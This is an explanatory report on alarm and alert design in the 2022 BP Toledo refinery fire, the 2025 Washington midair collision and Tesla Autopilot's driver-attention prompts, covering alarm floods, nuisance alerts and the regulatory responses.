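A gas detector near the drum set off a local horn at 6:30, but a configuration error had disabled the matching console alarm, which could have warned the control room about the vapour. The detector's reading was still available on the screen to anyone who looked for it. The federal workplace regulator, OSHA, later cited BP because some control room screens were slow to load, which could also delay operators in an emergency.

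### Milford Haven and the alarm guides

On 24 July 1994, lightning disrupted the Texaco refinery at Milford Haven in Wales. The control system showed a valve as open when it was shut. Liquid built up behind the valve, and a vessel in the flare system eventually overflowed. About 20 tonnes of hydrocarbons escaped and exploded, injuring 26 people. In the last eleven minutes before the explosion, the two operators received 275 alarms, one every 2.4 seconds, close to Toledo's peak rate.

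Britain's Health and Safety Executive investigated and recommended limiting alarms to the number an operator can monitor, making safety-critical ones easy to distinguish, and giving operators an overview that includes material balances. It also advised that a plant's ultimate safety should not depend on an operator's response to an alarm. Each recommendation applied to Toledo 28 years later.

The accident was a major reason for EEMUA 191, a guide to alarm systems first published in 1999 by the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association. The International Society of Automation (ISA) followed in 2009 with a standard, ISA-18.2. Under both, engineers should be able to justify each alarm by naming the danger it signals and what the operator should do about it. If the operator's only task is to pass on the message, ISA-18.2 suggests moving the message to another system.

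ISA-18.2 recommends that an alarm system spend less than about 1% of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191 also has limits for the period after an upset. It describes 20 to 100 alarms in ten minutes as "hard to cope with", and more than 100 as so many that operators will very likely stop using the system. Toledo's console averaged 102 alarms every ten minutes between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m.

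The CSB points out that 1% of a month is about seven hours, so a refinery could have seven hours of alarm flooding in a single shift and still meet the target. The board therefore wants ISA to set targets for how long individual floods last and how high they peak. Even so, the day of the accident alone would have put the refinery over the 1% target. More than ten alarms occurred in 99 of that day's ten-minute periods (68.75%), which is 2.3% of a 30-day month.

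The existing measures had also indicated a problem two months earlier, in July 2022, when the refinery was restarting after maintenance and 13% of ten-minute periods exceeded the limit. BP's rules classed this as "challenging", the worst of three grades, and required weekly reviews and an action plan. Start-ups always produce extra alarms, so the figure was easy to dismiss. The CSB did not establish whether BP had followed those rules over the longer term, so it is hard to tell whether the refinery needed better targets or more attention to its existing ones.

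### How solid is the limit of ten?

Several organisations give ten alarms in ten minutes as the most that a person can handle, but their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The CSB notes that many industry guides refer readers to ISA-18.2. The Abnormal Situation Management (ASM) Consortium, a research group of companies and universities, refers to EEMUA for rates after an upset. The CSB's report supports the limit with such guides and cites no experiment in which operators handled alarms at different rates. The CSB also accepts that the number of alarms that counts as a flood can vary with the plant and the person.

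A single number cannot be exact, because some alarms take more work than others. An operator can dismiss a familiar repeat in a second or two, while one unfamiliar alarm may need ten minutes of thought. Xiao and colleagues estimate that finding and checking one value on a nuclear control screen takes 5.5 to 12 seconds, which gives a rough sense of scale. At that pace, an operator could check between five and eleven values in 60 seconds, enough to investigate a simple problem, but none in two seconds.

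The limit is therefore a reasonable rule of thumb for designers, and the difference between nine alarms and twelve means little. The exact number hardly matters for Toledo, because the console received at least 48 alarms in every ten minutes from 5:41 until the fire. The operators would have been over the limit even if it were twice as high and they had divided the work perfectly.

### Removing alarms without hiding the wrong one

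Engineers have several ways to reduce the number of alarms in an upset:

- A deadband stops an alarm from switching on and off when a reading hovers near its limit. An alarm set at 68% might clear only when the level falls below 65%.
- A delay makes the system wait before it sounds an alarm, in case the reading returns to normal.
- Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a limited time.
- State-based alarming changes or silences alarms automatically according to what the equipment is doing. A pump that is switched off on purpose does not need a low-flow alarm.

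The refinery already used shelving, priorities and some state-based alarms. The CSB concluded that fuller use of methods such as deadbands and delays would have made the alarm flood more manageable and could have let the operators stop the naphtha. Its own figures make the second claim doubtful. Six alarms accounted for 47% of the 765 that sounded between 5:30 and 6:45. Removing them would have cut the average from 102 alarms every ten minutes to about 54. The alarms came from 203 different sources, and if each source had sounded only once, the average would still have been 27.

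Cutting repeated alarms would have helped, especially if it had made the alarm about flow into the mix drum look credible. But to get below ten, the refinery would have needed far fewer alarms to begin with, or software that grouped alarms with a common cause. Engineers now hope AI can help with this kind of grouping.

Each method can also hide something important. The accumulator's level rose from 65% to 89% in less than two minutes, and a one-minute delay would have taken up more than half of that time. At 6:06 an operator shelved the absorber tower's two high-level alarms, about three minutes before the tower overflowed into the mix drum. He probably considered them redundant, since the operators were filling the tower on purpose. But shelving removed the tower from the list of active alarms just as its level began to explain the alarms that followed.

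State-based alarming could have done the same thing automatically. Everyone regarded the gas plant as bypassed, so a simple rule might have silenced its alarms, including those for the tower that overflowed. This kind of suppression is safe only if the software has correct information about the equipment's state, and in this case even the operators didn't know it.

### The safeguard that designers deleted

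In 2016, while BP was designing the gas plant, a review team removed an interlock from the plans. It would have automatically closed the naphtha valve when the absorber tower got too full. The team judged that a pressure-relief valve was enough protection. A relief valve can keep a tower from bursting, but it doesn't stop liquid from leaving through a gas pipe, a route the team had not considered.

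An earlier upset, in November 2019, had made the route obvious. Operators opened the same valve for the same reason, and naphtha flowed through the bypass into the mix drum, but they cut off the flow before it reached the furnaces. BP's investigators concentrated on a blockage elsewhere in the gas plant and recommended nothing to prevent another overflow. The CSB does not report how many alarms the operators faced in 2019, so comparing the two events does not show what difference the alarm flood made.

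In 2022 the tower's high-level alarms sounded at 5:53, about sixteen minutes before naphtha entered the mix drum. An interlock set to act at about that level would have closed the valve without anyone having to read an alarm or work out a cause. The accumulator would then have kept filling, and the operators might have lost the compressor they were trying to protect. Losing it would have been expensive, but refineries are designed to withstand that.

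BP had counted the operators' response to alarms as one of its safeguards against this overflow. Safety analysts often estimate risk by multiplying the chance that each safeguard fails, which works only if the failures are independent. In an invented example, a tower threatens to overflow once in ten years and an operator misses the alarm one time in ten, so the refinery should expect one overflow in a hundred years. This estimate can overstate the protection an alarm provides, because an upset that fills the tower also sets off hundreds of other alarms. If the operator then misses the important one half the time, the refinery should expect an overflow every twenty years.

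Managers could also have ended the alarm flood by shutting down the unit causing most of it. The crude tower's pressure had exceeded its relief setting eleven times during the day shift. Between about 3:00 and 4:00 p.m., refinery leaders discussed stopping the tower or circulating oil through it without new feed, and decided against both. One of them wrote an email summarising the meeting but never sent it, and the night shift did not learn that these options existed. A board operator later said he had regarded the evening's trouble as a "normal upset".

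On this evidence the missing interlock was the more serious fault. An interlock would have worked even with inexperienced operators, a crowded alarm list and a poor handover, all of which the refinery had that evening. The alarm flood and the displays best explain why two operators failed for more than an hour to undo their own action. Better displays might have been enough to save the brothers, but nobody has tested this on operators facing the same upset in a simulator with fewer alarms. The refinery had no simulator for the crude tower.

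### What changed afterwards

BP sold its share of the refinery in February 2023. According to the CSB's *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Issues Final Report into Fatal 2022 Fire* (2024), the board made no recommendations to BP because the company no longer ran the site. It made four recommendations to the new operator, Ohio Refining Company, two to the American Petroleum Institute and one to ISA.

The new operator had already made several physical changes. The mix drum now drains automatically to the flare system, and an alarm sounds when its two level gauges disagree by more than ten percentage points. A limit on the naphtha valve caps the flow at about 10,000 barrels a day, roughly what the drain to the flare can carry. A new procedure also tells operators when to stop the crude tower or put it into circulation. According to the CSB, the procedure would have required them to do so before noon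 on the day of the accident.

In December 2024 the board judged that its recommendation on alarms had been acceptably met and closed it. The CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* describes a revised alarm policy that includes EEMUA's guidance for upsets. The refinery now measures alarm floods daily as well as monthly, and its engineers review each instance of a console exceeding a set number of alarms in ten minutes. A review of which alarms the crude unit needs has "significantly improved" the performance of that unit's console, but the summary gives no alarm rates from before or after the review.

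The recommendation for engineered safeguards against overflow was still open at that point. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2024), the company has installed them in the crude unit and the gas plant, but the board wants them for every vessel in the refinery. The other two recommendations to the company are closed. Messer's *Board Action Report* (2025) records that in May 2025 the board accepted an alternative to the changes it had requested to the policy on abnormal situations. A second *Board Action Report* by Messer (2025) records that the board closed the recommendation on employees' authority to stop unsafe work.

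Also in May 2025, the board accepted ISA's plan to add targets for individual alarm floods to ISA-18.2. The recommendation stays open until ISA carries out the plan, according to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025). The American Petroleum Institute has been drafting guidance on preventing towers and drums from overflowing. Messer's *Board Action Report* (2026) lists that work as unfinished in July 2026, 21 years after the Texas City explosion.

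## The 2025 Washington midair collision: one alert for every level of danger

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River, half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. A conflict alert had sounded in the control tower for 19 of the last 26 seconds before the collision. The controller had far fewer alerts than the operators at Toledo, but his alert looked and sounded the same whether two aircraft were about to collide or pass safely. That weakness was a minor cause of the accident. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) mainly blames the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, and the air traffic system for relying too heavily on pilots to see and avoid each other.

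### How the two aircraft met

PSA Airlines flight 5342, a CRJ700 regional jet from Wichita with 64 people on board, was approaching runway 1 from the south. The controller wanted more room between arrivals so that waiting aircraft could take off, and asked the crew to land on runway 33 instead. They agreed, so they had to turn right, away from the usual approach, and then left over the river towards the shorter runway. The helicopter, callsign PAT25, was flying down the river on Helicopter Route 4 with a crew of three. An instructor was testing the pilot on flying with night vision goggles and also handling the radio.

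One controller was handling both airplanes and helicopters, although the tower could have split the work between two people. Ninety seconds before the collision, he was handling seven airplanes and five helicopters. In the last three minutes, he made about 7.7 radio transmissions a minute, up from about 4.5 earlier. Every pilot could hear the controller, but the two crews could not hear each other because helicopters and airplanes used different frequencies.

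The controller relied on "visual separation" to keep the aircraft apart, a procedure in which a pilot reports seeing the other aircraft and takes responsibility for staying clear of it. FAA guidance sets no minimum distance for visual separation.

| Time (p.m.) | Before impact | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 8:46:02 | 1 min 57 s | The controller tells the helicopter crew about the jet. The instructor reports it in sight, and the controller approves visual separation |
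| 8:47:33 | 26 s | The tower's conflict alert starts |
| 8:47:39 | 20 s | The controller asks the helicopter crew whether they have the jet in sight |
| 8:47:40 | 19 s | A voice in the jet's cockpit announces "Traffic, traffic" |
| 8:47:42 | 17 s | The controller tells the helicopter to pass behind the jet |
| 8:47:44 | 15 s | The instructor reports an aircraft in sight and again asks for visual separation, which the controller approves |
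| 8:47:52 | 7 s | The conflict alert stops |
| 8:47:54 | 5 s | Another airliner calls, and the controller turns to it |
| 8:47:58 | 1 s | The jet's nose starts to come up sharply |
| 8:47:59 | 0 s | The alert starts again and the aircraft collide |

When the instructor first reported the jet in sight that night, it was 6.5 nautical miles away and one of five airplanes approaching from the south. The controller had described it as "circling" to runway 33, but that word is missing from the helicopter's cockpit recording. The crew may have been watching a different airplane. The NTSB found that they were unaware of the impending collision.

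The helicopter crew never heard the full instruction to pass behind the jet. Someone in the helicopter pressed a transmit switch for 0.8 seconds while the controller was speaking, which blocked the words "two five pass behind that". The instructor then answered as if the controller had only asked about the jet again. Aviation radios of this kind do not tell a speaker that another transmission has blocked his own, so the controller did not know what the crew had heard. The operators at Three Mile Island likewise knew what command had been given but not its result.

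Pilots normally read an instruction back so that the controller can check they heard it correctly. The instructor's reply did not include the words "pass behind", but the controller approved the request anyway. The FAA published a standard in 1994 for radios that prevent blocked transmissions, but has approved only one manufacturer's design under it.

### Three calculations behind one alert

The conflict alert is software that monitors radar tracks and warns the controller when two aircraft may come too close. Its three algorithms check for linear, manoeuvre and proximity conflicts. Some of the logic predicts where the aircraft are going, and some uses their current positions.

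Whichever algorithm detects the conflict, the controller gets the same signals. A tone sounds, the letters "CA" flash beside each aircraft on the radar display, and the pair appears in a list at the top left of the screen. The controller can see immediately which aircraft are involved, but has to work out how close they will come, and how soon, from their positions, heights and directions.

Controllers at the airport told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft that were already moving away from each other. The alert could also continue after they had dealt with a conflict. In both cases, a controller who checked would correctly decide to do nothing, but the alert itself would be no different from one for a real emergency.

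Investigators could hear the alert tone behind 18 of the controller's transmissions in the half hour before the collision. One long alert can be heard behind several transmissions, so this is not a count of alerts. Replayed radar data for the last 18 minutes showed five separate activations, or about one every three and a half minutes. That is frequent enough to become routine, but far below the rate that engineers call an alarm flood.

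### What the controller did with 26 seconds

The aircraft were 1.6 miles apart and converging when the alert started, according to *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* (Soper, 2026), a presentation by the investigator who led the NTSB's air traffic control group. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. He waited for its pilot to reply, then called PAT25 about six seconds after the alert began.

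The controller's words probably mattered more than his delay. FAA rules require a controller who sees aircraft in unsafe proximity to issue a "safety alert" immediately. The alert gives the position of the other aircraft and, if feasible, tells the pilot to turn, climb or descend, ending with the word "immediately". The controller instead asked a question, and never warned the jet about the helicopter. The NTSB thought the question had taken less mental effort than composing a safety alert. It concluded that a standard safety alert would have let either crew act to avoid the collision.

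*Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007), a study for the FAA, cites research showing that a radio exchange about a manoeuvre takes 10.8 seconds on average. An aircraft set up for landing then needs another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start to climb, for a total of 21 to 23 seconds. The alert began 26 seconds before the collision, which left enough time for both steps, but only 20 seconds remained when the controller first called. A later instruction could still have worked, because the aircraft needed only a small change of path to miss each other. But a controller with so little time cannot spend much of it working out how serious an alert is.

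### How many conflict alerts are nuisances

The 2007 study is the main evidence the NTSB cites on how controllers respond to these alerts. Allendoerfer and colleagues matched alert records with voice recordings from FAA facilities and checked whether the controller had said anything relevant to the aircraft involved. They analysed 607 conflict alerts from 5 en route centres, which handle aircraft flying between airports, and 17 terminal facilities, which handle aircraft near airports.

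| | En route | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts with usable recordings | 231 | 376 |
| No radio response | 62% | 44% |
| Alert too short for a response to have ended it | 31% | 36% |

When controllers did respond, they had done so before the alert started in 67% of cases. The researchers estimated that 81% to 87% of conflict alerts were nuisances that told the controller nothing useful. The range appears to come from adding the alerts that got no response to those that controllers had already acted on:

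Terminal: 44% + (67% × 56%) ≈ 81.5%

En route: 62% + (67% × 38%) ≈ 87.5%

If only useful alerts count as real, these figures give terminal alerts a positive predictive value of less than one in five. That standard may be too strict, because an alert about a conflict the controller has already acted on is still useful if the solution is failing.

The Washington alert was of this kind, because the controller had approved visual separation nearly a minute and a half before the alert started, and the study counts visual separation as a response. If the aircraft had missed each other, the same method could well have classed the alert as a nuisance. Although separation was failing, the alert looked to the controller exactly like the many that appear when separation is working.

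The NTSB summarises the study loosely. It writes that the majority of conflict alerts got no response, but the terminal figure it gives is 44%. Only the en route figure is a clear majority, and the two groups combined come to about 51%.

### Had the controller stopped taking alerts seriously?

The 2007 study gives good reason to worry that frequent nuisance alerts desensitise controllers, but it does not show that this happened in Washington. Allendoerfer and colleagues measured responses by counting radio messages, so a controller who checked the display, saw that the aircraft were safe and said nothing would count as not responding, even though the alert is meant to prompt that check.

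None of the 1,573 conflict alerts in their wider sample led to an operational error, the FAA's term for a controller letting aircraft get closer together than the rules allow. The sample can therefore show that controllers hear many unhelpful alerts, but not that these alerts cause them to miss important ones.

The nuisance rate in the Washington tower may have been different too. Only 34 of the 607 alerts came from Potomac, the radar facility that serves the capital's airports, and the data were about two decades old by the time of the collision. Rates can also vary widely with the equipment. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* describes a West African system in which experts judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts false, partly because the position data from different sensors did not align.

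The best evidence is the controller's own behaviour, and he does not seem to have ignored the alert. He called the helicopter as soon as he had finished another exchange, and three seconds later he gave an instruction that might have helped. Wilson (2026), in another NTSB presentation titled *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342*, calls desensitisation "a concern" but does not say that it affected the controller that night. She puts more emphasis on his expectation that visual separation would work because it had worked so many times before. He seems to have trusted the helicopter crew too much rather than discounted the alert.

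The supervisor is more likely to have been desensitised, because he did not recall the alert. But he had been supervising for more than two hours without a break, and the NTSB attributed his poor awareness to complacency and reduced alertness from the long stint. The assistant controller, whose job included watching for conflicts, heard the alert while she was writing down what the helicopters were doing.

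### Would a graded alert have helped?

In 2007, Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended graded alerts, which become more noticeable as the danger grows. They also recommended better ways to suppress nuisance alerts, including a "snooze" that would switch an alert back on if the situation got worse. More than 17 years later, the Washington tower still had only one level of alert.

An FAA manager told the NTSB's hearing that available software improvements could give each of the three algorithms its own colour or sound. This would be easy to understand but would not necessarily show severity. A controller who knew that the proximity algorithm had triggered an alert, for example, still would not know whether the aircraft would miss by 300 feet or by 30. A better scale would combine the predicted distance between the aircraft with the time left.

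Traffic data from the airport suggest that the top alert level would have to be reserved for the closest encounters. From October 2021 to December 2024, airplanes and helicopters came within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other about 390 times a month, or 13 times a day. An urgent alert for every such encounter would soon become routine. Helicopters on Routes 1 and 4 came within 500 feet of airplanes only about 5.6 times a month. An alert limited to encounters that close might sound once or twice a week, rarely enough to stand out.

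The real figure would be higher, because software has to predict encounters, which is hard when aircraft are turning and radar updates their positions only about every five seconds. The existing alert stopped seven seconds before the collision, just as the jet was finishing its turn towards the runway. The turn may have changed the predicted paths enough to cancel the alert. Like flight 447's stall warning, the alert stopped while the danger remained.

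Graded alerts would still have suited this accident better than colour-coded priority suited Toledo, where the operators needed to know where the liquid was coming from. The controller knew which aircraft were involved and had a prescribed response available, so he mainly needed a reason to stop treating the situation as normal.

The NTSB concluded that clearer signals of severity would probably speed up responses to the most critical alerts. That is plausible, but the NTSB relied on the nuisance-alert study and hearing testimony, not on a trial comparing controllers with and without graded alerts. Even with graded alerts, the controller would still have to work out what to say in a safety alert under pressure. The radar system already has both aircraft's positions, so it could in principle display the direction and distance the controller needs to read out.

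### Why the jet's crew got no instruction to climb

The jet had its own alert system, TCAS II, with two levels of alert. It detects nearby aircraft by sending signals to their transponders, radios that reply with the aircraft's identity and height. The lower alert, a traffic advisory, marks the other aircraft on a display and announces "Traffic, traffic". Pilots should then look for the aircraft but not manoeuvre on the advisory alone. The higher alert, a resolution advisory, is an instruction to climb, descend or level off. The airline trained its pilots to follow it promptly, even if a controller had told them to do something else.

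TCAS II does not give resolution advisories to a descending aircraft below 900 feet above the ground. The jet was at 448 feet when it got the traffic advisory, so the system could not follow it with a resolution advisory to climb. Below 400 feet, it would not have announced the traffic advisory aloud either.

Designers set these limits to prevent nuisance alerts. With the original limits, aircraft waiting on the ground to take off could trigger resolution advisories for crews coming in to land. Newer transponders report whether an aircraft is on the ground, which removes part of the problem, but the limits were not changed.

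The traffic advisory did not give the helicopter's position. To find out, the pilots would have had to look down at a display while turning at low altitude towards a short runway at night. Two pilots who flew a similar approach in a simulator for the investigators rated the workload as not tolerable. The jet's crew did not mention the advisory and apparently saw the helicopter only about one second before impact.

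The helicopter had no TCAS. Its pilots had tablets that could show nearby traffic, but the crew was probably not looking at them. Other pilots in the battalion usually strapped the tablets to their thighs and did not monitor them on these low routes, because flying took all their attention. The tablets also gave spoken alerts, but the helmets could not play them.

### What the simulations of better displays found

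The NTSB reconstructed what other equipment would have shown the two crews. Some of this equipment uses ADS-B, which lets aircraft broadcast their GPS positions. Most aircraft in busy American airspace must broadcast their positions ("ADS-B Out"), but the FAA does not require them to have receivers ("ADS-B In"). For the collision avoidance systems, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology's Lincoln Laboratory ran each set-up at least 100 times with different errors in the position data. ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, has one version for airplanes (Xa) and another for helicopters (Xr).

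| Equipment | Simulated result |
|---|---|
| Jet with an ADS-B In display | Spoken alerts 59 and 35 seconds before impact, giving the helicopter's direction and distance |
| Helicopter's tablet, with sound in the helmets | Spoken alert 48 seconds before impact |
| Jet with TCAS II, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision down by more than 65% |
| Jet with ACAS Xa and the existing height limits | Traffic advisory 8 seconds earlier, but no resolution advisory |
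| Jet with ACAS Xa, resolution advisories allowed down to 300 feet | Risk of a near collision down by more than 90% |
| Helicopter with a draft version of ACAS Xr | Risk of a near collision down by more than 50% |

The earlier spoken alerts are the most convincing result, because they would have told the pilots where to look. An Australian report that the NTSB quotes found that traffic alerts made pilots' visual searches eight times as effective. The ADS-B simulation shows when the alerts would have sounded, but not whether the crew would have found the helicopter among the city lights.

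The percentages apply only to this encounter. The laboratory counted a near collision whenever the aircraft passed within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and it assumed that pilots obeyed every resolution advisory within seconds. The NTSB's summary describes the best result as a 90% cut in the risk of an actual collision, but the simulation did not measure that risk directly.

Lower limits would allow more resolution advisories close to the ground, including some that would direct crews to abandon safe landings. Under the existing limits, ground receivers already recorded about 15 advisories a month within ten nautical miles of the airport. The NTSB therefore asked the FAA to study whether lower limits are feasible before requiring them.

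No manufacturer had ACAS X hardware or a certified ADS-B In display for the CRJ700, and the helicopter version of ACAS X was still in development. Changing the height limits in existing TCAS software might have been quicker, but it helped less in the simulation.

### How much the alert mattered

In its statement of probable cause, the NTSB first blamed the FAA for placing a helicopter route close to a runway's approach path, not regularly reviewing the route or the available data, and not acting on recommendations to reduce the risk. It also blamed the air traffic system's heavy reliance on visual separation. After a near collision in the same place in 2013, a working group in the tower proposed removing or moving Route 4, but Soper notes that the FAA chose not to.

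The other causes include the helicopter crew's failure to stay clear of the jet, the tower team's loss of situation awareness under a high workload, and the lack of safety alerts to the crews. The Army had also not made sure that its pilots knew how inaccurate their altimeters could be. The helicopter was at about 278 feet when it hit the jet, where the route's ceiling was 200 feet. The statement lists the limits of the two aircraft's own alerting systems as a contributing factor but does not mention the design of the tower's conflict alert.

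This ranking is reasonable. Even at 200 feet, the helicopter would have passed less than 80 feet below the collision point, a tiny margin for a route that depended on pilots seeing each other in the dark. The conflict alert began only after the route, the altitude limit and visual separation had all failed to keep the aircraft apart. The tower had enough staff that evening to give the helicopters their own controller, who might have noticed the conflict before any alert sounded.

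The FAA removed that part of Route 4 from its charts in March 2025. This is a better safeguard than any change to the alert, since it keeps helicopters away from the approach path without relying on anyone to notice a warning. But controllers at other airports also use visual separation for mixed traffic, and a clearer alert could help them on the rare occasions when that separation fails.

### The FAA's response

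In a letter of 17 February 2026, the NTSB (2026) made 33 recommendations to the FAA. In the two that concern the conflict alert, it asked the FAA to make the alerts "more salient and meaningful", based on the severity of the conflict (A-26-20), and to train controllers on the improved system (A-26-21). It also recommended requiring ADS-B In wherever aircraft must already have ADS-B Out, adding directions and distances to spoken traffic advisories, and alerting controllers or crews when one radio transmission blocks another.

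By September 2026 the board had judged 11 of the FAA's 33 responses unacceptable, according to Airways Magazine's *NTSB Rejects FAA Responses to 11 of 33 DCA Crash Safety Recommendations*. These included the FAA's position on requiring ADS-B In, although a senior FAA official had supported such a requirement at the NTSB's hearing. It is unclear how the board rated the responses on the conflict alert, or whether the FAA has begun to change the alert.

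Congress could itself require some of the cockpit equipment. In July the NTSB urged lawmakers to reconcile competing House and Senate safety bills, as Ryan (2026) reported in *NTSB Presses Congress for DCA Safety Bill*. Aircraft around the airport were still getting too close to each other in August, despite some changes since the collision, according to Skores (2026) in *A passenger jet that came too close to Trump's Marine One helicopter*. In a November report, the National Academies called for stronger safety oversight and a full assessment of how much traffic the airport can handle, according to Ryan (2026) in *National Academies Warns of Continued Safety Risks at DCA*.

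## Tesla Autopilot: prompts meant to keep drivers attentive

Tesla's Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which controls the car's speed and keeps a set distance from the vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which steers to keep the car in its lane. SAE International, an engineering standards body, classes such systems as Level 2, or partial automation. The driver remains responsible for everything the car does, has to watch the road constantly, and may have to take over at any moment. Bainbridge thought people were bad at this kind of monitoring, and Autopilot requires it of ordinary drivers instead of trained pilots or plant operators.

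The car prompts drivers when it detects signs of inattention. In 2024 the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, concluded that these prompts had not kept drivers attentive enough. Tesla had already changed them in a recall of two million cars, but nobody has yet shown that the changes worked.

### How the car checks for attention

Autopilot infers a driver's attention from behaviour that usually goes with it. The original check uses a sensor that detects turning force on the steering wheel, so a nudge from a knee registers but a resting hand may not. Turning a scroll wheel on the steering wheel also satisfies this check. In May 2021 Tesla began adding a second check, which uses the camera above the mirror to detect inattentive drivers, according to release notes reproduced by Teslarati.

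If the driver does not respond to a prompt, the car escalates in stages. *Finding windows of opportunity* (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024), a study funded by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), describes these stages in a 2020 Model 3, whose only screen is in the middle of the dashboard.

| Stage | On the screen | Sound | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Small grey hands on a wheel, a request for slight turning force, a flashing blue light | None | Up to about 15 s |
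| 2 | The hands turn red and the light flashes faster | One short tone | Up to about 10 s |
| 3 | The light flashes faster still | Two short tones | Very brief |
| 4 | Large red hands and a notice that Autosteer is unavailable | Continuous tone | The car slows until the driver takes over |

A driver who reaches the fourth stage cannot use Autosteer again on that drive. Designers make the first prompts gentle because a sudden loud alarm can annoy drivers or startle them into swerving. But someone looking at a phone may miss a silent icon, and at 70 mph a car travels about 470 metres in 15 seconds. The car sometimes escalated its prompts sooner.

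### Crashes that an attentive driver could have avoided

NHTSA opened investigation EA22-002 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles. Fortune (2022) reported that the agency had found many drivers had their hands on the wheel, as Tesla required, but still did nothing. In crashes with video, the emergency vehicles should have been visible for an average of eight seconds before impact.

The agency eventually reviewed 956 crashes in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) excludes 377 of them because another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not fully engaged or the evidence was unclear. In 211 others, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path. Those crashes killed 14 people. For 109 of them, investigators could work out how long an attentive driver would have been able to see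 the hazard:

| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

Investigators could also establish how drivers responded in 135 incidents. In 82% of these, the driver either did not brake or braked less than a second before the crash. The drivers had nevertheless satisfied Tesla's attention check.

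The timing of the prompts helps explain why they did not prevent these crashes. In 90 of the 109 cases, the hazard was visible for less than ten seconds. Even a prompt that began when the hazard came into view might not have made a sound before impact. These prompts can regain the attention of a driver who has been distracted for a while, but they do not warn of specific obstacles.

Another 111 crashes involved a mode change the driver probably did not intend. Turning the wheel too hard cancelled Autosteer but left cruise control on, so the car kept its speed and drifted out of its lane. In 43 of the 55 cases NHTSA studied in detail, the crash came less than five seconds later. Drivers respond to Tesla's prompt by applying slight force to the same wheel, so a driver who responds too strongly could cause this mode change. NHTSA does not report how many overrides followed a prompt.

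Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer and then resumed lane centring automatically. Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched Autosteer off, which NHTSA thought could discourage people from taking part in the driving. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* gives this view some support. Owners of cars with shared steering were 40% to 48% less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But the survey measured what owners said they would do, and people who like to steer may choose such cars.

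NHTSA called Tesla an industry outlier for combining weak attention checks with a system that drivers could use very freely. When it closed its investigation, NHTSA described a "critical safety gap" between what drivers expected of Autopilot and what it could do. Some other automakers also had weak safeguards. IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* found that many of the 14 systems it rated did not adequately check whether drivers were watching the road.

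The crash records cannot show whether Autopilot made drivers less attentive. A driver who hits something that was visible for ten seconds was probably not looking, whether or not automation was on. Distracted driving of all kinds killed 3,275 people in the United States in 2023, according to NHTSA figures cited by Fortune (2025). To learn how the prompts affect drivers, researchers also need to observe drivers who do not crash.

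### A month with Autopilot

Mueller and colleagues studied 14 people who had never used partial automation. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent each of them a 2020 Model 3 for a month and gave them about an hour and a half of training. Cameras recorded the driver, the screen and the road. Over 12,161 miles on Autopilot, the drivers received 3,858 prompts, about one every three miles. Of these, 98% ended in the silent first stage.

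| | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage prompts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated prompts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Lockouts | 9 | 1 |
| Driver had a hand on the wheel when the prompt began | 80% | 43% |

The drivers learned to stop the prompts before they escalated but did not become more attentive. In the periods around first-stage prompts, the share of time with no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. Glances away from both the road and the screen rose by 9 points, as did time spent on phones, food and other non-driving activities. By the fourth week, drivers also took their hands off the wheel about a second sooner after a prompt ended.

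Drivers using Autopilot looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage prompt. This fell to 56% during the prompt because they were looking at the screen. The on-screen instruction was to apply force to the steering wheel, with no mention of the road, so drivers could comply without looking up.

About half of the first-stage prompts went to drivers who already had at least one hand on the wheel but had not turned it enough for the sensor to detect. The prompt was much like a nuisance alert to those drivers, and they may also have learned from it that keeping a hand on the wheel had little benefit.

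Mueller and colleagues see the fall in escalated prompts and lockouts as evidence that strong consequences deter misuse. That is reasonable for escalated prompts, but one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the fall in lockouts may mostly reflect that driver's learning. They also found that drivers responded faster, but the improvement was modest. First-stage prompts became about 0.4 seconds shorter, while the time drivers took to put a hand back on the wheel did not change.

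The study had no comparison group driving without prompts, and such drivers might have been even less attentive. The researchers also analysed behaviour only around prompts, and the drivers were getting used to a new car as well as to Autopilot. Still, the results are good evidence that people adapt to whatever the car checks. In these cars, Autopilot checked attention by measuring force on the wheel and did not yet use the camera for this.

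A related study of Volvo's Pilot Assist found a similar problem. One of the three groups of drivers was distracted for more than 30% of the time it used the system, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*. The groups had different software versions, but the researchers could not tell whether that explained the differences between them.

### What the 2023 recall changed

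On 12 December 2023 Tesla filed a recall covering every car with Autopilot, acknowledging that its controls might not be enough to prevent misuse. Owners received the fix as a software update. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024) lists five changes:

- The prompt's text became larger and moved higher on the screen in the Model 3 and Model Y.
- The car checked attention more closely just after the driver turned Autopilot on.
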